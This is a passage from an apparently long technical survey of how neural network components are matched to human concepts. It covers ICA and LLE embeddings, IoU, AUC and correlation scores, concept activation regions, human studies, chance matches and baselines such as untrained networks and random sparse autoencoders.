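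The score is also a poor measure of concept quality. Across nine classes and six networks, only 15 to 24 of the 32 concepts were clearly distinct, and the duplicated or ambiguous ones didn't affect the score. TraNCE still assigns each concept one fixed vector of channel weights, so it would summarise a concept that follows a curve by a single direction. Akpudo and colleagues mention LLE and Isomap as other nonlinear options but didn't test them.

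### One concept, a different vector for each image

A single direction can also fail when a concept's vector varies from image to image. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023) studied this variation in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*. They learned a new set of channel weights for every image, whereas Fong and Vedaldi had learned one set per concept. They chose the weights **v** so that **v** · **a** was high at positions inside the labelled object and low elsewhere, then clustered the resulting vectors.

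Their main dataset had 3,212 labelled objects or groups of objects from 19 categories, and they tested six networks, including convolutional networks and transformers. In the two object detectors, the vectors for "car" formed separate clusters for near, middle-distance and distant cars. The image classifiers had only the near and middle-distance clusters, perhaps because their training photographs mostly show objects close up. But distance is continuous, and clustering would split even a continuous line of vectors into groups. Running PCA or LLE on the vectors might show whether the three groups are separate.

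Different concepts also overlapped. More than 20% of the vectors' nearest neighbours belonged to another category, and "car", "truck" and "bus" were often mixed up. Some of this overlap came from the labels, because the same vehicle sometimes had two labels and "truck" covered everything from vans to semi-trailers.

Each vector separates an object from one particular background, so the spread doesn't show that the concepts are curved or scattered. In the two-concept ICA example, weights proportional to (2, 1) detect *s*₁ well if nothing else varies within the image, but if *s*₂ varies in the background, the weights need to be proportional to (2, −1). These two vectors are 53 degrees apart, although the concept's pattern is the same in both cases.

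Mikriukov and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on context and use it to search for similar scenes, such as cats next to computer monitors. They also found that noise changes the vectors. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 10% of the maximum pixel value, the average correlation between the original and new vectors was between 0.47 and 0.85, depending on the layer.

Averaging the vectors within each cluster gave a few vectors per concept. These located objects about as well as Fong and Vedaldi's single vector, or slightly better, while one average over all the images did worse. A few vectors per concept therefore seem to recover most of what is lost by averaging over all the images.

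### How far linear directions can go

Directions are still easier to work with than curved embeddings because researchers can add or remove them inside the network and compare their values across images.

Several directions can also cover a curve in pieces. Suppose 12 directions are evenly spaced around the circle of edge angles. The worst reconstruction error is sin 15°, or 26% of the radius, if only one direction can be active at a time, and zero if two neighbouring directions can be active together. LLE could add the order in which the pieces join up, which the directions alone don't provide.

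Flat subspaces may be enough for many purposes. Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAXBENCH*, compared ways of representing concepts with many values in language models. They replaced part of a model's activations with points sampled from each representation and scored the resulting text from 0 to 2, partly for how many different values of the concept it mentioned. For days of the week, they could also fit a smooth curve through the average activations of the seven days:

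| Model | Best single direction | Best flat subspace | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.33 | 1.84 | 1.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.39 | 1.81 | 1.71 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.73 | 1.72 | 1.73 |

Subspaces clearly beat single directions, but the curve clearly beat the subspaces in only one model. Much of the subspaces' advantage came from centring them on the concept's average activation instead of zero. Fitting the curve also required knowing the order of the days, which an unsupervised method would have to discover.

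*Concepts Are Distributions* (2026) offers similar evidence from a model that processes both images and text. It describes an attempt to insert concepts into the model's representation of 150 images. Using only a concept's average vector worked for 2% of the images. Adding variation along four flat directions around the average raised this to 59%, compared with 50% for the representation of a real object. The method did not need to model curvature here.

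LLE is worth using on image networks only if it beats a flat subspace with the same number of coordinates. InceptionV1's curve detectors would be a good test, because orientation is easy to vary in synthetic images and the additional Fourier modes suggest that one plane isn't enough. If two LLE coordinates predicted the orientation of new curves better than the best two linear components, that would be direct evidence that the curvature matters.

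## How a component is scored against human concepts

Researchers can measure the orientation of a synthetic curve exactly, but for a concept such as "wheel" they usually have only labels marking which image patches show one. They then score a component by comparing its value *y*ᵢ for each patch *i* with a label *c*ᵢ that is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it isn't. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, found that the scores in 19 earlier studies, though they look very different, are all functions of such values and labels. The same component can score almost perfectly on one function and close to zero on another.

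### Correlation with a label

The ordinary (Pearson) correlation is

*r* = (1/*N*) Σ (*y*ᵢ − μ_y)(*c*ᵢ − μ_c) / (σ_y σ_c),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each list. If a fraction *p* of the patches show the concept, this becomes

*r* = (*m*₁ − *m*₀) √(*p*(1 − *p*)) / σ_y,

where *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the component's mean values with and without the concept. The ICA wheel component described earlier, with a value of about 10 on the 1% of patches that show wheels and −0.1 elsewhere, has a correlation of 1.

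Some researchers report only the difference *m*₁ − *m*₀, which favours rare concepts. For an ICA component with variance 1, a correlation of 0.3 corresponds to a difference of 0.6 if the concept appears in half of the patches, but 3.0 if it appears in 1% of them.

Rank correlation replaces each value by its position in the sorted list. It suited the bird photographs used by Leemann and colleagues, where averaging over each species gave many distinct values, but it works badly for a rare yes-or-no label. If 1% of patches show wheels, a component that ranks all of them above every other patch still has a correlation of only 0.17, because most of the ranking is among patches without wheels.

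### Area under the ROC curve

The ROC curve shows what happens as a threshold on the component moves from high to low. It plots the share of concept patches above the threshold against the share of other patches above it. The area under the curve (AUC) has a simple meaning:

AUC = P(*y*₊ > *y*₋) + ½ P(*y*₊ = *y*₋),

where *y*₊ is the value for a random patch with the concept and *y*₋ the value for a random patch without it. A perfect ranking scores 1 and an unrelated component about 0.5. The AUC needs no threshold, and stretching the component's scale doesn't change it.

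AUC is also a weak measure for rare concepts. Suppose a component has one value on all wheels, which appear in 1% of patches, and a lower value everywhere else. Its AUC is 1 for the label "wheel" and still 0.9975 for "front wheel", a label for half of those patches, because the rear wheels are a tiny share of the patches without the label. The component's correlation with the label falls from 1 to 0.71.

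### Overlap with a labelled region

Labels that outline a concept in the image allow a stricter test. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared each channel with the labelled regions in Broden, a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours to scenes. For each channel, they found the threshold that it exceeds at 0.5% of all positions in the collection. They then enlarged the channel's map to the size of the labels and marked the region *M* above the threshold. If *L* is the labelled region, the score is the intersection over union:

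IoU = Σ |*M* ∩ *L*| / Σ |*M* ∪ *L*|,

where the bars count pixels and the sums run over images. For example, if a component's mask has 200 pixels, the label has 150 and they share 70, the union has 200 + 150 − 70 = 280 pixels and the IoU is 70/280 = 0.25.

Bau and colleagues call a channel a detector if its IoU exceeds 0.04. This threshold is low, since two masks of 200 pixels each exceed it if they share 16 pixels. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that even in ResNet, the network Bau and colleagues had found most interpretable, only a small fraction of channels exceed it.

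The fixed threshold can also cause a low IoU. If a component's mask covers 0.5% of the total image area and sky covers 10%, the IoU can't exceed 0.05, even if the whole mask lies in the sky. Choosing a threshold for each component on a separate set of images would reduce this bias against common concepts.

The score also depends on which images are included. Bau and colleagues summed over all images with labels in the concept's category (such as objects or textures), while Fong and Vedaldi used only images that contain the concept. If the component in the example also marks 1,000 pixels in images without the concept, Bau and colleagues' score falls to about 0.05, while Fong and Vedaldi's stays at 0.25.

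Bau and colleagues also asked people whether their method's labels fitted the patches with the highest activations. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to classify scenes, raters accepted 71% of the method's labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the method's labels and 82% of those written by people, partly because Broden has few words for simple colours and textures.

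In their best-known experiment, they randomly rotated the 256 channels of that last layer. The rotated layer contains the same information, but its directions matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. Matches therefore depend on the choice of directions. After whitening, ICA also chooses a rotation, so a random rotation is a natural baseline for it.

### Which scores detect a wrong label

Oikarinen and colleagues give an example with pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A channel responds only to the dogs and the cat, so the right label is "pet". If we score a label by the fraction of activating pictures that fit it, "animal" also gets a perfect score. IoU instead gives 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

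They turned this idea into two tests, which they ran on vision and language models. The first randomly removes half of a correct concept's labels, making the concept too narrow. The second adds random labels until the concept has twice as many, making it too broad. A good score should fall in both tests. They also measured how well each score ranked correct pairs of units and concepts above incorrect ones, using units with a known function, such as a classifier's outputs. A value of 1 on this measure means a perfect ranking.

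| Score | Fell when the concept was too narrow | Fell when it was too broad | Ranking of known pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% of units | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| AUC, with the unit ranking the inputs | 52.8% | 100.0% | 0.76 |
| Difference in means | 59.8% | 99.3% | 0.70 |
| Share of top inputs that fit the label | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.67 |
| Rank correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% | 0.09 |

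Correlation, IoU, cosine similarity and one version of the area under the precision–recall curve passed both tests. Other measures failed mainly on rare concepts. Correlation failed the second test when half of the sample was inputs with very high activations, so researchers should compute it on a random sample of patches.

The best label for a component can depend on which reasonable score is used. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) found only a small positive correlation between AUC and IoU for pairs with a non-zero IoU. It also shows a case where a label with an IoU of zero described a unit better than the label selected using IoU.

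### Matching components to concepts one to one

Scoring each component by its best concept lets many components claim the same one. In the bird experiment by Leemann and colleagues, for instance, all 30 components could in principle have matched the same attribute. One-to-one matching prevents this by choosing the pairing π that maximises

Σᵢ *s*(*i*, π(*i*)),

where *s*(*i*, *j*) is the score of component *i* for concept *j* and no two components may have the same concept. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing efficiently.

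Yamagiwa and colleagues matched components between networks by taking the highest remaining score at each step. This is simpler than finding the best overall pairing, but it can give a lower total. Suppose component A scores 0.9 for "wheel" and 0.8 for "car", while component B scores 0.8 for "wheel" and 0.1 for "car". The step-by-step method pairs A with "wheel" and then B with "car", for a total of 1.0. The best pairing is A with "car" and B with "wheel", for a total of 1.6.

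One-to-one matching is appropriate if each concept should have its own component. It is too strict when a method splits a concept across two components, because only one of them gets credit.

### Agreement between clusters and labels

If a method sorts patches into clusters, we can compare the clusters with the labels. Purity is the share of patches whose label is the most common one in their cluster. It reaches 1 when every patch has its own cluster. Normalised mutual information is 2*I*(*K*; *C*) / (*H*(*K*) + *H*(*C*)), where *K* is the cluster, *C* the label, *I* their mutual information and *H* the entropy. It measures how much we learn about the label from the cluster, and it also tends to rise with the number of clusters.

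The adjusted Rand index corrects for this. It starts from *R*, the share of all pairs of patches that the clusters and the labels treat alike, either putting both patches together or keeping them apart. It then subtracts *E*, the share expected by chance:

(*R* − *E*) / (1 − *E*).

Suppose 50 of 100 patches show wheels. One cluster contains 40 of these and 10 other patches, and a second cluster contains the rest. Then *R* is 0.68 and *E* is 0.50, so the index is 0.35, even though 80% of the patches are in the right cluster.

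These scores require every patch to have exactly one label. They suit mutually exclusive classes, such as dog breeds, but concepts like "striped" and "wheel" would need separate comparisons because a patch can show both or neither.

### Signed components and regions in an embedding

The sign of an ICA component is arbitrary, so a score must not depend on it. For correlation we can take the absolute value, and for AUC the larger of AUC and 1 − AUC. For IoU we have to make one mask from the highest values and another from the lowest, and score each. If ICA returns the wheel component with its sign flipped, the highest values belong to patches without wheels, and the IoU of their mask is zero.

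Both ends of a component can also respond to the same concept. Suppose one end responds to dark-to-light edges and the other to light-to-dark edges. The concept "edge" would then have a correlation near 0 and an AUC near 0.5, even though the component detects edges well. Scoring the two ends separately, or using the component's absolute value, would reveal this.

With LLE, a concept can be a region anywhere in the embedding. On the circle of edge angles, for example, the concept "horizontal edge" covers two short arcs on opposite sides, one for edges darker above and one for edges darker below. Anyone looking at the plot could outline both arcs exactly, but each coordinate has zero correlation with the concept and an AUC of 0.5. A mask of one coordinate's highest values covers only one of the arcs, so its IoU is at most 0.5.

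| Measure | Signed ICA component | LLE coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | suitable, using the absolute value | only if a coordinate rises or falls steadily with the concept |
| AUC | suitable for common concepts, in whichever direction is higher | same limit as correlation |
| IoU | suitable, with a mask for each end | needs a region chosen on other images |
| One-to-one matching | suitable if each concept should have its own direction | penalises a property that takes up two coordinates |
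| Cluster agreement | rarely suitable | suitable if the embedding falls into separate groups |

It is better to predict an angle's cosine and sine from the LLE coordinates than the angle itself, because 359° and 1° are almost the same angle but far apart as numbers.

### Concept activation regions

*Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) presents a general test of whether a concept occupies a region of activation space. The test extends the concept activation vector, an earlier method that trains a linear classifier to separate activations with the concept from those without it and uses the classifier's weights as the concept's direction.

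They illustrate the limits of a linear classifier with tigers, zebras, lions and cows. If the four classes sit at the corners of a square, with tigers opposite zebras, a straight line can cut off any one class, so the network's linear final layer can recognise all four. But no straight line separates the striped animals from the other two.

Their method measures whether an activation vector **a** lies closer to examples with the concept or without it. Given *N* examples of each kind, the concept density is

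ρ(**a**) = (1/*N*) Σ κ(**a**, **a**ₙ⁺) − (1/*N*) Σ κ(**a**, **a**ₙ⁻).

**a**ₙ⁺ and **a**ₙ⁻ are the examples with and without the concept, and κ is a kernel, a function that is large for nearby vectors and small for distant ones. A common choice is the radial kernel exp(−γ‖**a** − **a**ₙ‖²), where γ sets how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. The concept's region could be wherever ρ is positive, but Crabbé and van der Schaar draw its boundary with a support vector classifier, which saves computation because it needs only some of the examples. Because a radial kernel depends only on distances, rotating the activations doesn't change the result.

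They tested the method on networks for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), heartbeat recordings and bird photographs. For each concept, they trained the classifier on 200 examples with the concept and 200 without, then tested it on 100 others. It was substantially more accurate than a linear classifier, especially in later layers. But in two of the InceptionV3 layers, it was no more accurate on some of the bird concepts than on shuffled labels.

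A classifier can detect a concept with high accuracy even if the network doesn't represent the concept itself. Crabbé and van der Schaar chose concepts that they could tie unambiguously to the network's classes, including loops, vertical lines, horizontal lines and curvature for MNIST. If "loop" means the digits 0, 6, 8 and 9, the classifier can learn it from a layer with ten well-separated digit clusters, just as it could learn an arbitrary set such as 1, 4, 5 and 7.

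They also calculated the share of each class that falls inside a concept's region and compared it with the true share of the class that has the concept. The two correlated at 0.86 to 1.00 on the three datasets, compared with 0.52 to 0.74 for the corresponding score from concept activation vectors. This comparison favours the new method because an accurate classifier reproduces the true shares automatically, whereas the older score measures whether strengthening the concept raises the probability of the class.

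The same classifier would work on LLE coordinates, and could outline both arcs of horizontal edges.

### Why clusters are easier to classify than concepts

*In Search of Meaning*, a pilot study by Bíla and Farkaš, used concept activation regions to compare human concepts with clusters found without labels. They used a three-layer convolutional network trained on MNIST and the same four concepts. At each layer, they trained a classifier with a radial kernel for every concept. They also grouped the layer's activations by agglomerative clustering, which starts with single points and repeatedly merges the closest groups, and trained the same kind of classifier to recognise each cluster.

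On average, the clusters were easier to classify than the concepts at every layer, and both became easier with depth. The clusters' advantage is almost built in, because the clustering method groups nearby activations and the classifier then decides membership by nearness in the same layer. Even if the activations were spread evenly along a line, with no real groups, a clustering method could cut the line in half and a classifier would find the cut almost perfectly. Images that share a concept, such as containing a loop, don't necessarily lie close together. Bíla and Farkaš give essentially the same explanation.

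They attribute the improvement with depth to the network gradually separating its classes. That would make the concepts easier to separate too, since each digit's shape largely determines whether it has a loop or a straight line. The comparison doesn't show whether any cluster corresponds to a concept. An adjusted Rand index between the clusters and the digits, or the overlap of each cluster with each concept, would test that more directly.

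### Directions learned without labels

Two studies by Doumanoglou and colleagues provide the most extensive scores for unsupervised directions in convolutional networks. The first, *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas, 2023), is based on the idea that an image patch shows only a few concepts. For example, a patch showing a car does not also show a plane or the sky. The method therefore searches for perpendicular directions such that each patch scores highly on only a few.

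Each direction has a threshold, and a smooth step function turns a patch's value on it into a number *y*ᵢ between 0 and 1. Dividing each number by their sum gives shares *q*ᵢ, and the method minimises the entropy

−Σ *q*ᵢ log₂ *q*ᵢ,

which is zero when a single direction has the entire share. Other terms require at least one confident response per patch and penalise directions that hardly ever respond. The result is a rotation of the channels, chosen for sparse responses instead of independence.

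To evaluate the directions, they labelled each one with its best concept in Broden and measured the IoU on held-out images. They summarised the results in two scores, S¹ and S². Both are defined as integrals over all possible IoU thresholds, but S¹ equals the sum of the IoUs of all directions. S² counts each concept only once, using the best direction with that label.

In the last convolutional layers of ResNet18 and VGG16, the learned directions had a higher S¹ than the single channels. S² improved in ResNet18 but stayed about the same in VGG16. A set of 660 directions learned with labels had a lower S¹ than the unsupervised directions but a higher S², because the unsupervised method often found several directions for the same concept.

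Doumanoglou and colleagues suggest that interpretable directions should be perpendicular. They report that the directions learned with labels were nearly perpendicular, with average angles of 86° and 88° in the two networks. These averages are weak evidence, because random directions in 512 dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. The closest pairs were only 46° and 58° apart.

The second study, *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025), drops this restriction and learns separate directions for reading a concept and for writing it, like the two sets of weights in ICA. It uses only patches that seem to show the concept to estimate the writing direction as cov(**a**, *z*)/var(*z*), where *z* is the value that the reading direction gives. For an ICA component, the same formula computed over all patches gives the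 component's writing direction exactly. The method also uses the network's predictions, which should be uncertain where every concept detector is uncertain.

The table compares one of its two variants with single channels and PCA in the last convolutional layer of five networks, using as many directions as channels. Each cell gives S¹, then S².

| Network | Directions | Single channels | PCA | 2025 method |
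|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 512 | 34.6 / 18.7 | 19.4 / 5.6 | 52.5 / 37.8 |
| EfficientNet | 1,280 | 35.9 / 7.1 | 48.0 / 3.1 | 40.4 / 19.1 |
| InceptionV3 | 2,048 | 84.6 / 14.3 | 69.9 / 4.2 | 170.8 / 32.1 |
| VGG16 | 512 | 30.6 / 10.3 | 30.3 / 3.5 | 41.2 / 11.1 |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 90.4 / 16.6 | 74.3 / 3.6 | 209.2 / 33.0 |

The new method had the highest S² in every network, though only narrowly in VGG16. Both scores are necessary because PCA had a high S¹ in EfficientNet even though many of its components matched the same few concepts. The absolute overlap is still small; in ResNet18, an S¹ of 52.5 over 512 directions is an average IoU of about 0.10.

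The 2025 paper also reran the 2023 approach with a newer optimiser. With 448 directions in ResNet18, it scored 54.3 on S¹ and 26.4 on S², compared with 31.8 and 18.2 for non-negative matrix factorisation and 18.1 and 5.6 for PCA. Allowing directions that aren't perpendicular and adding two terms to keep them interpretable lowered S¹ to 47.1 but raised S² to 29.0.

Directions learned with labels still matched the concepts better. In ResNet18, their average IoU was 0.20, twice that of the unsupervised method. The main difference was in recall. On average, 81% of the patches an unsupervised detector marked contained its concept, but it found only 20% of the patches that did, compared with 60% for the supervised detectors. Using labels to reset only the thresholds raised recall to 43% but lowered precision to 60%. Strict thresholds, rather than poor directions, therefore explain part of the low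 overlap.

These comparisons don't include ICA, and PCA's poor results say little about how it would do.

### Asking people whether the images belong together

People can recognise a sensible pattern even when nobody has named it, which scoring against labels would miss. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, recruited 481 participants for three experiments on ResNet50 and VGG16. In each trial, participants saw nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that barely activate it. They then chose which of two new images belonged with the first group, so guessing would be right half the time.

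The units in each network were 80 single channels and 80 elements of learned dictionaries. For each channel, Colin and colleagues took the 300 images that activated it most, used non-negative matrix factorisation to learn ten dictionary elements from the layer's activations on those images, and kept the element that was most often the strongest.

In the first ResNet50 experiment, participants were right 83.5% of the time for dictionary elements and 78.8% for channels. But they could solve some trials from the subject of the images alone, such as when one group showed monkeys and the other didn't, without working out what the unit responds to. The second experiment therefore used weakly activating images from the same or related categories. The gap widened, with accuracy at 85.1% for dictionary elements and 76.2% for channels. In VGG16, with the same control, the figures were 81.5% and 77.1%.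 Accuracy for dictionary elements rose with depth in both networks, but accuracy for channels showed no clear trend.

ResNet50 was easier to interpret than VGG16 when participants saw dictionary elements, but not when they saw channels. ResNet50's dictionary elements were spread over more channels than VGG16's, so looking at channels one by one may have hidden more of the elements' structure.

The dictionaries had an advantage because the method picked out the most common pattern among each channel's top images. Colin and colleagues did this to allow a matched comparison, and they note that dictionaries learned from all of a layer's activations still need testing. They also say their control for subject matter was only partly successful. As in the earlier study of principal components, participants could give the right answer without being able to name the pattern.

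Colin and colleagues did not test ICA or LLE. Their task would work for ICA if each end of a component counted as a separate unit. For LLE, the example images should come from a small region of the embedding instead of being those with the highest values on one coordinate.

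## When a match with a human concept means something

A search over enough components and concepts will find a match even if the two have nothing to do with each other. Suppose a layer yields 64 components, and people have labelled 1,000 images for 1,000 unrelated concepts. That makes 64,000 pairs to compare. The correlation between two unrelated variables over *N* images has a standard deviation of about 1/√*N*, so the best correlation among *M* pairs is roughly

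*r*_max ≈ *z*_M / √*N*,

where *z*_M is the typical largest absolute value among *M* draws from a standard normal distribution. For 64,000 draws it is about 4.4, so the best correlation by luck is about 0.14. With only 100 images it is about 0.42 (after a small-sample correction).

Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, derived the distribution of the largest chance correlation between one variable and the best combination of *s* others from a large pool. The calculation above extends their simplest case, *s* = 1, to 64 components. Combinations reach much higher correlations by chance than single variables do, which matters for LLE because predicting a concept often takes several coordinates. In one of their examples, a standard method chose 25 of 47,292 gene measurements in 90 people to predict another gene's activity, and the fit had a correlation of 0.92. They point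 out that even a correlation this high should be compared with the best that chance could produce.

Rare concepts make the problem worse. Suppose each component has a high value in 5 of the 1,000 images and the same low value in the rest, and each concept appears in 5 images. About 13 of the 64,000 unrelated pairs would share two images by chance, giving each of those pairs a correlation of 0.40.

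*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) demonstrates such false matches in BERT, a language model, with random weights. Although the network had learned nothing, some principal components of its activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, at the usual 5% significance level. A standard correction for multiple comparisons removes these matches. The title refers to a 2009 study that showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "activity" that tracked the emotions in the photographs, because the analysis didn't make this kind of correction.

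The simplest remedy is to pick the best concept for each component on one set of photographs and compute the score again on another. On 1,000 new photographs, a chance match has an expected correlation of zero, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The highest correlation among 64 such matches would still be about 0.08.

Shuffling the labels shows how high the best match can score by chance with the same components, concepts and scoring method. Each image gets the complete list of labels from another randomly chosen image, so labels that occur together, such as "wheel" and "car", stay together. The researcher then repeats the whole search and records the best score. The repeated search has to redo every choice the researcher made using the labels, such as the threshold for a mask or the value of *k*. After 1,000 shuffles, the real best score should exceed at least 95% of the recorded scores.

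### Baselines that a match has to beat

A match that passes these tests reflects a real association, but it might have appeared without the decomposition or without training the network. Five baselines help check for this.

| Baseline | What it suggests if it scores just as well |
|---|---|
| Random rotation | the method's choice of directions adds nothing |
| Single channels | the layer didn't need decomposing |
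| PCA | variance alone is enough to find the concept |
| Pixels | the concept is easy to read from the image itself |
| Untrained network | the architecture is enough, without any learning |

For ICA, the rotation should be done in the whitened space. Bau and colleagues found that rotating AlexNet's channels removed most of the matches, but this doesn't happen in every layer. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) repeated the experiment on a normal ResNet-50 and found the same decline. In a modified ResNet-50 with no activation function at the layer in question, the number of interpretable units stayed about the same after rotation, and in ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, it rose. This is probably because ReLU acts on each channel separately, which makes the channel axes special. Without ReLU, the next layer's weights could undo any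 rotation. Single channels are therefore a strong baseline after ReLU but may be a weak one elsewhere.

When a regression uses all the LLE coordinates together, rotating them is useless as a baseline because the regression can undo the rotation. PCA with the same number of coordinates is the better comparison in that case.

The pixel baseline applies the same decomposition to the image patch beneath each position. Sky is usually smooth and either blue or grey, so a component of the raw pixels may match "sky" quite well. ICA on ordinary photographs also returns filters that resemble edge detectors, so an edge component in an early layer is weak evidence of what the network learned.

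The untrained network should have the same architecture as the trained one and receive the same images, and the researcher should repeat the whole procedure on it with several sets of random weights. Paulke, Hansen and colleagues (2026) included one untrained network in *Local Concept Embeddings in the Context of Self-Supervised Learning*. Without using labels, they trained three copies of an encoder on street scenes from German cities: one to recognise two altered versions of the same image (Barlow Twins), one to remove noise, and one to tell which part of an image a patch came from. A fourth copy kept its random weights. For each image and each concept (road, building, vegetation, car and person), they then computed a vector of channel weights and sorted the vectors into clusters.

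| Agreement between clusters and concepts | Untrained | Patch location | Barlow Twins | Noise removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised mutual information | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Adjusted Rand index | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Error rate | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

Without the first column, a score of 0.47 would look like partial success. Random filters respond differently to grey asphalt and green leaves, which may be enough to separate some of the concepts. However, Paulke and colleagues fitted every vector to a labelled mask before clustering, so their experiment measures how well labelled concepts separate in each network. It doesn't show that ICA or LLE would find those concepts. They also don't report how much the scores vary across different sets of random weights.

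The same baseline has raised doubts about sparse autoencoders in language models. According to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), scores for how well a verbal description predicts a component's activity can be surprisingly similar for trained models and models with random weights. Tests with labelled concepts separate the two better. In *SAEBench* (2025), simple classifiers detected such concepts with 94% accuracy from a trained model's activations and 84% from a random model's. If guessing gives 50%, training accounts for only 10 of the trained model's 44 points above chance.

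Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. They fixed either its directions or its encoder weights at random values and trained the rest. In a third version, the directions could move but kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting labelled concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour.

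The third version is less random than it sounds, because a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its start can still reach 0.6 with a concept at right angles to that start. But Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features occurred more often than others, to a realistic degree, three of the four designs reconstructed about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent. The fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore not enough to show that a method has found the right components.

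Good classification doesn't show that components match human concepts either. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced a network's final activations with scores for a list of concepts and trained a classifier on the scores. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, real concepts did only slightly better than the same number of random directions. This makes sense if the activations lie in a flat subspace with *m* dimensions, because the scores for any *m* random directions then almost certainly determine the activations completely, and the classifier can use all the information in them. The same argument applies to ICA, so high accuracy from a set of independent components doesn't mean that any of them is a concept.

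### How the labels affect the match

A component can match only the concepts that someone has labelled. In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, Räz (2023) connects this limit to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument, according to which the best explanation in a limited set may still be false because the true one may not be in the set.

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, measured how much the choice of labelled images matters. They used Bau and colleagues' method to label 123 channels of one ResNet18 scene classifier twice, once with images from ADE20k and once with images from Pascal. For 60 channels, the two labels were very different. Channel 239, for example, was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. In nine of the ten examples they print, the ADE20k score is between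 0.04 and 0.09, barely above the threshold for a match, so it isn't surprising that different images produced a different label.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also trained linear classifiers for 32 concepts, once on ADE20k and once on Pascal. The classifiers worked well on both datasets, but the average cosine similarity between the two weight vectors for the same concept was below 0.1. They suspect this is due to differences between the datasets, such as dogs appearing in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images. The best weights for detecting a concept also depend on what else varies in the images, so the network may still encode a dog the same way in both datasets.

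Concepts that occur together cause a problem that neither new images nor shuffling will expose. Suppose sky appears in 30% of images and planes in 10%, always in front of sky. A component that responds only to sky then has a correlation of 0.51 with "plane". If the dataset has no label for sky, "plane" could easily be the best match. Comparing images of sky with and without planes would reveal the mistake, because the component's correlation with "plane" among those images is zero.

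Sometimes the two properties belong to the same object. Räz notes that a network may respond to a shiny tube with horizontal bars where people see a plane. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, the philosopher Timo Freiesleben gives the example of a dataset in which basketballs are the only orange objects. No analysis of that dataset can separate "basketball" from "orange". Doing so requires new images, such as grey basketballs and orange cushions. For this reason, Räz recommends synthetic datasets that label body parts and textures as well as whole animals.

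Labels from another AI model introduce errors. Schmalwasser and colleagues tested this on synthetic pictures of coloured and textured shapes, where they knew the concepts in each picture. When they flipped a quarter of the labels at random, the concept detectors they trained were still right 98% of the time. With labels from CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, the detectors were right only 56% of the time. Random errors largely cancel out in training, but the detectors learn any mistake that goes along with something visible in the image, such as labelling all water as "boat".

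A component may also match a concept poorly because the concept is hard to detect. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear classifiers on ResNet18's features to detect the concepts in Broden and measured their average precision, adjusted for how common each concept is. The median was 7.6%, compared with 37.5% for the scene classes that such concepts are supposed to explain. For the CUB bird photographs, the medians were 2.3% for attributes and 65.9% for species. "Bathroom" was easier to detect than "toilet", "shower" or "bathtub", which makes it doubtful that the network recognises bathrooms by first recognising toilets. The gap may partly reflect the test, since a small object can be hard to detect from features that summarise the whole image. Training a classifier with labels is still worthwhile because it shows how high a component's score could reasonably be.

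Even correct matches are of limited use if there are too many. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people to mark which concepts were present in an image. Participants found 71.7% of the concepts present when they had 8 to check, and 56.8% when they had 32. When offered explanations of different lengths, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% preferred 64. This suggests limiting the number of concepts when explaining a single decision to a non-specialist. A researcher cataloguing a layer can work through 512 components, but should expect to show other people only a few.

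### Naming components by eye

Naming components by eye avoids the limits of a fixed label set but is prone to confirmation bias. Freiesleben warns that synthetic images made to activate a channel are ambiguous and change with the random starting image, which�makes it easy to see the human concepts one hopes to find. People may also be unable to recognise textures in these images that matter to the network.

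One safeguard is to have one person name a component from some images and another, who has seen only the name, predict which new images will give it high values. The researcher also mixes in random directions and components from an untrained network, without telling either person which are which. If people name these controls just as confidently, and the names predict just as well, then the names for the trained network's components aren't evidence that the network learned anything.

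### Repeating the match

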